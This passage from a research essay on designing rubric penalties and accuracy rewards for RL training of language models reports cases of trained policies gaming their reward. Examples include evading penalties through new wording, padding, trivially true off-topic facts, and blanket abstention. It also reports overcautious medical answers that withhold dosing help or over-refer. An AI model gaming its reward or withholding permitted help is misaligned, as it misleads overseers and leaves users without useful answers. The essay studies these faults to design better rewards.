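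They then tried to repair the preference model by adding about 15,000 new pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples. Each pair, built from training answers, matched a well-scored reply that had none of the listed habits with a reply that had at least one. The policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell, while its preference score kept rising.

They describe the habits that emerged under the new preference model as mostly different from the earlier ones. But at least six of the 15 new penalties closely resemble old ones, including those for stacked questions and for restating the patient's words. The extra pairs may not have removed the original biases, and the model's accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 percent. One new penalty targets replies as short as "Night." Many of the old habits were wordy, so the new pairs may have taught the preference model to reward extreme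 brevity.

These results don't carry over directly to rubrics. A preference model scores the whole answer, whereas a coverage rubric gives points for each added item, and those points can together exceed a fixed deduction. But Dynalize shows that penalties can restrain a policy for 200 steps when the main reward keeps pushing it toward the same faults.

### Guessing faults and observing them

In the first experiment, a model wrote the pitfalls from only the question and a reference answer, whereas the model that wrote Dynalize's penalties was given the policy's answers and told which ones training was about to reinforce. That difference could explain the results, since reading the answers can reveal faults that nobody would guess, such as the claim about milk. A penalty written this way also targets a fault that several answers contain, so it is likely to separate answers within a group,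 which GRPO requires.

The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. They used different rewards, policies and benchmarks, and many of the pitfalls probably rewarded additions. Neither study trained the same policy with guessed penalties in one run and observed penalties in another.

Observation is also slow to find rare faults. Suppose that a fault appears in 10 percent of answers, independently of one another, and that the model reading them always recognizes it. A sample of 32 answers then has about an 84 percent chance of containing the fault in at least two of the 16 groups. For a fault in 1 percent of answers, the chance is only 4 percent, so the first penalty for it would take about 125 training steps on average, which is too slow for dangerous advice. A rubric author should still write penalties in advance for rare, serious faults, and use observation to find common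 habits that nobody would guess.

Two studies of research and general-purpose assistants also added criteria during training, and both show how hard it is to isolate the effect of the negative ones. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that searches for sources and cites them. At each step, GPT-4.1 compared the assistant's answers to the same question and added criteria to that question's rubric, positive ones for strengths and negative ones for common faults. They give the example of copying passages word for word from the sources, which makes the citations look precise. Someone writing a rubric before training is unlikely to anticipate this fault.

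Training without any of these added criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to 2 points. Shao and colleagues removed the positive and negative criteria together, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss, if any, came from removing the penalties.

Their rule for dropping criteria could also remove penalties for rare but dangerous faults. To limit the amount of judging, they kept only the criteria whose scores varied most between answers. A yes-or-no item that applies to half the answers has a standard deviation of 0.50, while one that applies to a tenth has 0.30. If there are too many items, a penalty that rarely applies is therefore among the first to be dropped.

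*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used o3-mini to compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. The model looked for meaningful differences, including signs of gaming the rubric, and wrote new criteria based on them. The new criteria all had positive weights, so they could address a fault only by rewarding answers that avoided it, as in "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

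The table gives results on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with those of a reference model. Every row starts from the same kind of human-written rubrics.

| Criteria added to the rubric | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same general list for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| From single answers by the original model | 48.1% | 29.4% |
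| From comparing current and original policies | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| From comparing current and previous policies | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Criteria from comparisons beat the general list by about 10 points in the ordinary win rate, but by at most 1.2 points after the correction for length. On this benchmark, watching the policy gave little extra protection against padding. The criteria from comparisons had a clearer advantage on Arena-Hard, another benchmark that compares chat answers, where they scored 55.7 and 56.5 percent versus 53.8 for the general list.

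One of the printed examples suggests why. The task is to give an economical way to make a chemical from glyoxal and describe the hazards involved. Among the 13 new criteria, one gives 3 points for a concise answer with only the necessary steps. Five others, worth 13 points together, give points for material such as a purification strategy, an economic analysis and advice on larger-scale production. A model that compares two answers will find useful extras as well as faults, and if it writes a criterion for each, the rubric can reward longer answers than it did before.

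An author who uses this method to reduce padding should ask for faults only, as Baldo and colleagues did. The new items should be sorted the same way as the original ones, so that an omission penalty isn't included as a defense against padding.

### How policies respond to a penalty

The counseling run shows most clearly what happens to a habit after a penalty is added. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60 percent. Under Dynalize, it grew in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered it was added to the list.

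The less common habits, such as breaking up sentences with dashes or promising the patient that an exercise won't be a burden, disappeared within a few steps of being penalized. Others fell to a low rate and stayed there until the end of training. These included telling patients what they have realized before they say so, asking several questions at once, and opening with conversational filler.

This remainder may persist partly because GRPO has fewer chances to discourage a habit once it is rare. In some conversations, the habit may also raise the preference score by more than the 0.5 penalty. Some of the remainder may be false positives, since a judge that wrongly flags 3 percent of replies will still flag about 3 percent after the habit has gone.

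A habit can also return in a form that the penalty's wording misses. Over the 200 steps, the counseling list gained five separate penalties for lecturing patients about why an exercise works:

| Step | What the penalty describes |
|---|---|
| 25 | Scientific explanation when assigning a simple activity |
| 57 | Clinical reasons for suggesting a tool |
| 102 | A short lecture on why a symptom matters |
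| 162 | An extended account of how a technique works |
| 177 | A story about the nervous system before a proposal |

The second pass was supposed to reject overlapping penalties. Either it failed to, or the policy kept finding kinds of explanation that the active penalties didn't cover. The record doesn't show which happened, but either is a problem for a rubric author. If several penalties overlap, one explanation can lose 0.5 points several times, making the total penalty larger than intended.

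The filler penalty has the same problem on a smaller scale. It lists "Nice.", "Okay, so" and "Sounds good" as examples, but one of the printed replies from the end of the Dynalize run opens with "Got it.", which is the same kind of filler. An item is harder to get around if it describes the harm, such as an opening phrase that adds nothing to the reply, and makes clear that its examples are not a complete list.

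Retiring a penalty can also let the fault come back. In creative writing, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, later removed, and added again at step 45 with a new description. Keeping an unused penalty only takes up the judge's time, so there is little reason to drop one just because the policy has stopped triggering it. If the list gets too long to check at every step, the rubric author can check the retired penalties on a sample of answers about every 20 steps and restore any that apply again.

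### Designing a fair test

A fair test would change only the penalties. All runs would start from the same model and use the same prompts, coverage items, training judge and number of steps. They would differ in where the penalties come from:

| Run | Penalty items |
|---|---|
| No penalties | None |
| Guessed | A model writes them from the prompts alone |
| Observed | The same model writes them from a trial run's answers, and they stay fixed |
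| Updated | The same model adds penalties during training |

The three runs with penalties should have about the same number of items per prompt. Every item should be about added content and have a weight above the break-even size. Otherwise a difference could come from the wording or size of the penalties. Someone should also test the sign of every item before training.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale, the 95 percent interval around the difference between two versions extends about 4.5 points either way with three seeds per version and about 2.9 points with five. A single run of each version gives no estimate of this variation, so it can't show whether a small difference is a real effect or luck.

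Judges who can't see the rubric should compare the answers, since a score on a coverage rubric could hide the benefit. As before, the judges should come from at least two model families, rate each quality separately, and follow instructions written in advance. None of them should have written the penalties or served as the training judge.

The researchers should also choose the final step in advance and save checkpoints during training. In Dynalize, the apparent benefit depended on the length of training, and the gap was smaller at the best checkpoint than at the end. Researchers can pick the best checkpoint using a separate set of prompts, so that the test prompts don't influence the choice.

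If the observed penalties beat the guessed ones, watching the policy helps. If the updated penalties do no better than the observed ones, a single trial run is enough. If none of the three beats the run without penalties, the researchers should check how often each item applied before concluding that penalties don't work, because an item that never applied wasn't tested. People should also read a sample of answers from every run to look for the listed faults in new wording, which a judge working from the original list could miss.

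## What penalties cost in helpfulness

A policy can avoid penalties for false claims without gaining any knowledge. Asked about stomach pain after daily ibuprofen, it can give less information ("ibuprofen can affect the stomach"), hedge until it claims almost nothing ("various factors may play a role"), refuse to discuss medicines, or only recommend seeing a doctor. All four responses are less useful than a two-sentence answer that names the cause and recommends stopping the drug.

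Some of this caution is useful, because the doubtful claims a policy leaves out are often false. How much useful content is lost with the errors depends on the size of the penalty and on how well the policy can tell its doubtful claims from its sound ones.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a claim has probability $p$ of being right. It earns $w$ points if it is right and loses $v$ points if it is wrong, and leaving it out earns nothing. Including it changes the expected score by

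$$p\,w - (1-p)\,v$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{v}{w+v}$$

This is the break-even rule for padding, solved for the policy's confidence instead of the penalty. With $w = 1$, a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 percent, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90 percent.

Take a policy with ten candidate claims, which it holds with confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If those confidences are accurate, the penalty has these effects (the last column assumes that errors are independent):

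| Penalty | Threshold | Claims kept | Expected correct | Expected wrong | Chance of any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6.27 | 3.73 | Over 99% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 7 | 5.37 | 1.63 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.52 | 0.48 | 41% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.87 | 0.13 | 13% |

As the penalty rises, more correct claims are lost for each wrong claim avoided. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 loses 0.4 correct claims per wrong claim avoided. Raising it from 1 to 3 loses 1.6, and raising it from 3 to 9 loses 4.7.

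A penalty of about 1 suits a literature survey whose reader will look up every study. A wrong entry wastes a few minutes, but the reader may never find a study the survey left out. If the reader will copy the entries into a grant application without checking them, a penalty of 3 or more makes sense.

In a triage answer, which tells someone how urgently to get care, a penalty of 9 is reasonable for claims that reassure or recommend a treatment, such as "this pain is harmless" or "you can take naproxen". It works badly for warnings. A 20 percent chance of bleeding is too low to justify the claim "your stomach is bleeding", but high enough to justify sending someone to the hospital. The rubric's author should accept "black stools can mean bleeding", which is true whatever this person has, and reward the right urgency with a separate coverage item. Otherwise the policy may learn to drop the warnings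 along with the false reassurance.

The table also assumes that the policy can identify which claims are doubtful. If it can't distinguish among the ten, it gives each a 62.7 percent chance of being right, so it keeps them all at any penalty below about 1.7 and drops them all above that. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the table's assumption, since models' reported confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones. In one DeepSeek setting, the average confidence was nearly the same for both. A policy may still have better signals than its reported confidence, such as how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

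The judge's false alarms also limit how large the penalty can be. The better judge from the earlier example penalizes 80 percent of wrong claims and 10 percent of right ones. With that judge, the policy still keeps four claims when the penalty is 3, but an empty answer scores best when the penalty is 9.

### Scoring hedged claims

Hedging lets a policy keep a doubtful claim, which helps the reader if the hedges match the policy's confidence. But if the judge gives full credit to claims hedged with "may" and never penalizes them, the policy scores highest by hedging every claim. It then collects all 6.27 expected points with no deductions, and the reader can't tell the claim at 0.95 from the one at 0.2.

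A rubric can discourage this by attaching smaller rewards and penalties to hedged claims. Suppose a firm claim earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, while a hedged claim earns or loses 0.4. The policy should then omit claims it is less than 50 percent confident in, hedge those between 50 and 81 percent, and state the rest firmly. Of the ten claims, it should state three firmly, hedge four and drop three. The answer contains 5.37 expected correct claims, as many as with a penalty of 1, but its firm statements contain only 0.28 expected errors.

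### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Examiners have long faced the same problem with students who guess. Under negative marking, a wrong answer loses points and a blank doesn't. With five options and a quarter-point deduction, the threshold for answering is a 20 percent chance of being right, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists several exams that use or have used such penalties, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. It notes that the instructions include the rule, so students can decide when to guess.

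Most tests of language models have no such rule. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Rubrics made up of coverage items create the same incentive to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which makes answering worthwhile only above confidence $t$. (They print a penalty of 2 for a target of 75 percent, but their formula gives 3.)

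They argue for stating the target because the right penalty depends on the use. If the target is hidden, a model tuned for one level of caution will do badly at another, and nobody can say which model is best overall. If the instructions state the target, a single model can adjust, answering more questions at 50 percent than at 90. An auditor can check this by running the same questions at several targets and seeing whether the error rate falls as the target rises.

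Kalai and colleagues propose this for evaluation and don't report training a model this way. A rubric author could try it by varying the penalty $v$ between prompts and stating it in each one, so that the policy learns to adjust its caution to the stated penalty instead of being equally cautious everywhere. The policy would still need usable confidence estimates. A user asking about a stomach ache won't specify a penalty, so whoever deploys the model would have to.

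### Accuracy rewards and lost detail

Training for accuracy can make answers less detailed, but it doesn't have to. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions that call for long factual answers. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. Precision is the share of claims that the search results supported. The win rate is based on GPT-4o comparing the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

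| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitating its own most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| The same, then learning from pairs of answers | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

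Imitation cut supported claims by a quarter. The reward for precision alone increased them, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. The policy had learned to state facts that were easy to get right but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding more supported claims made this problem worse.

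For the relevance reward, a judge compared each answer with one from a reference model, and the policy earned 0.1 if its answer was better. This was enough to raise the win rate above 50 percent while keeping nearly all of the gain in precision, and unsupported claims still fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Automated graders produced all of these figures, and no people checked them.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a cancelling condition instead. An answer earned 1 if a judge found nothing in it that contradicted the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. After training on this score, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per answer on requests for biographies, down from 30.0, but its correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 percent. A policy trained on the share of supported claims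 fell to 42.2 percent, and its answers drifted toward general, trivially true statements.

The all-or-nothing reward has a serious weakness, though. "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so the policy gains nothing by making a correct claim instead of abstaining. In the threshold formula, $w$ is zero and the threshold is 100 percent. A second term in the training objective kept the policy answering by penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. When the researchers weakened that term, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers, and tripling it restored the detail.

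They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10 percent on any general benchmark, which helps explain why the reported losses are small. The rival policy dropped 23 percent on AlpacaEval, so they may not have applied the rule to it in the same way. An author who uses the same reward should also use these safeguards.

Other reward formulas give explicit credit for content. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines precision with recall of facts that the original model could already express correctly, so the policy loses reward when it leaves those facts out. By contrast, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a conciseness score that gives 1 to an answer with no extra details and 0 to a rich, comprehensive one. That score may suit quick factual questions, but it would penalize a good literature survey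 for being comprehensive.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

On short factual questions, researchers can score abstention separately from error. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this reward with a two-way reward that gave −1 to anything but a correct answer, and with R-Tuning, which teaches a model by example to say "I don't know" to questions it repeatedly failed. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, without access to search.

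| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
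| Llama3.1-8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With Llama, the three-way reward removed more than half of the errors and about one in 30 correct answers. With Qwen, it removed nearly one in five correct answers. The loss was greatest on the hardest set, MuSiQue, where Qwen's correct answers fell from 7.9 to 3.6 percent and its wrong ones from 76.7 to 5.3 percent. Few users would regret that trade, but Qwen declined to answer about nine questions in ten.

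Qwen had similar error rates after training with R-Tuning and with the three-way reward, but R-Tuning led to only about half as many correct answers. Both policies abstained heavily, and the R-Tuning policy did so on far more questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

GRPO can make a model abstain too often on hard questions. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with a fixed three-way reward can lead the policy to abstain constantly, after which learning stops. This happens because abstaining always has the advantage in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help in those groups, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training on questions that the policy sometimes gets right should help, because correct answers raise the group mean and reduce the advantage of abstaining.

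Another option is to change the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns $a$ points, the policy should answer only when its confidence exceeds $(v+a)/(w+v)$, so with $w = v = 1$, a reward of 0.2 raises the threshold from 50 to 60 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the reward during training, using the policy's several attempts at a question to estimate its confidence. They report no loss of accuracy, but their method beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

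### Refusals and referrals in health advice

In medicine, a model can avoid penalties by answering "see a doctor," which is rarely wrong. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested what such answers can leave out. In one case, a patient takes a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. The psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe it, the next appointment is six weeks away, and ten days of pills remain. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus 4.6 warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, but declined to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule all five times.

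Gringras scored harm from omissions separately from harm from bad advice. Across matched cases for five models, answers to patients included 68.9 percent of the important actions likely to trigger a model's caution, while answers to doctors included 82.0 percent. For other important actions, the figures were 71.2 percent for patients and 72.9 percent for doctors. The models could evidently have told patients more in some of these cases.

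Gringras compares this to defensive medicine, where doctors order needless tests because a missed test brings more blame than an extra one. A reward that penalizes bad advice but ignores omissions could plausibly have the same effect, but the study trained no models, so it can't show this. Gringras ranked five models by amount of safety training, and the ranking was almost unrelated to how much more they withheld from patients. The cases are unrepresentative, since the benchmark kept only those that triggered caution in at least four models during pilot tests. The right answer is also debatable, because no guideline validates a ten-day schedule and the reference answer describes it as an incomplete emergency measure.

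The grading shows how easily a rubric can hide lost helpfulness. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a detailed grader, found some harm from omission in 551 answers. Gemini 3 Flash, with a simpler rubric, gave 477 of those answers a score of zero for such harm. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. That rubric capped the harm score of any refusal that pointed to usable help, so a better judge wouldn't have fixed it. (Opus may also have been too strict, and it was grading some of its own answers.)

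Outright refusals are uncommon in medical question answering. *HealMed* (2026) found rates between 0 and 0.44 percent for four commercial models across nine languages, but it counted only answers that explicitly declined and offered nothing substantive. The alprazolam answers would not have counted as refusals. Safer models also don't always refuse more harmless instructions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models refused an average of 11.9 percent of harmless instructions, and these refusal rates were almost unrelated to how often the models carried out harmful ones.

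Over-referral is a bigger concern, but it often occurs alongside under-referral. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that, in a structured test, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 64.8 percent of cases suitable for home care and too little in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies. A larger penalty for missed emergencies might reduce the second figure but increase the first. Reducing both requires the policy to better distinguish emergencies from cases suitable for home care.

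Some models err mainly by recommending too little care. *Dental-TriageBench* (2026) found that models missed many more necessary referrals than dentists did, while the dentists accepted slightly more unnecessary ones. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese symptom descriptions, the model was unsafe because it repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action when the symptoms called for it. A rubric author who assumes that every health model is overcautious could make such a model more dangerous.

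The right balance depends on local conditions. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage for Nigerian primary care, sets the penalty for treating an emergency locally at 50 in a scenario where referrals are little burden. If the penalty for a needless referral were 1, referral would be worthwhile above a 2 percent chance of an emergency. In another scenario, hospitals are near capacity and the penalty for a needless emergency referral is 8. If the penalty for treating an emergency locally were still 50, the threshold would rise to 14 percent.

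A rubric can account for both kinds of error. For a person with mild stomach pain and no warning signs, its author could deduct points for "tells the person to go to the emergency room" and give credit for "explains which symptoms would need urgent care". For the alprazolam case, a coverage item could give credit for an interim plan that doesn't depend on the help the patient has already failed to get.

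### Measuring the cost

A single accuracy score can rise because the policy gets more claims right or because it makes fewer claims. The measurements below help distinguish these cases, and an author should take them before and after training.

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Correct and wrong claims per answer, counted separately | Fewer errors at the expense of useful content |
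| Share of a fixed list of key points that the answer covers | Easy, irrelevant facts in place of the ones that matter |
| Accuracy when the policy has to give its best guess | Whether it has forgotten an answer or is withholding it |
| Refusals on harmless prompts, including indirect ones | Answers that offer alternatives and avoid the question |
| Needless referrals and missed emergencies, reported separately | Blanket advice to see a doctor |
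| How often it hedges, and how often its firm claims are wrong | Hedges that don't follow its confidence |
| Preferences of users or experts who can't see the rubric | Losses that the other measures miss |

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2 percent of questions after training on PopQA, a set about obscure facts. When it was forced to guess, its accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent before training. Training had made the model more selective about answering without reducing its knowledge.

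*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which suggest something else without answering. Judges from two model families agreed on 95.2 percent of the responses that both classified. Small samples can mislead, because a policy that refuses none of 100 harmless prompts could still have a true refusal rate of about 3 percent. The prompts should include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about the daily limit printed on an ibuprofen package.

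The fairest way to compare two policies is at the same number of errors. In the ten-claim example, one policy with the same knowledge makes 1.63 expected errors under one penalty and 0.48 under another. An author can train or prompt each policy at several penalty sizes and plot correct claims against wrong ones. If a new penalty item only moves the policy along its old curve, a different value of $v$ would have had the same effect. The item has improved the policy's answers if they contain more correct claims for the same number of errors.
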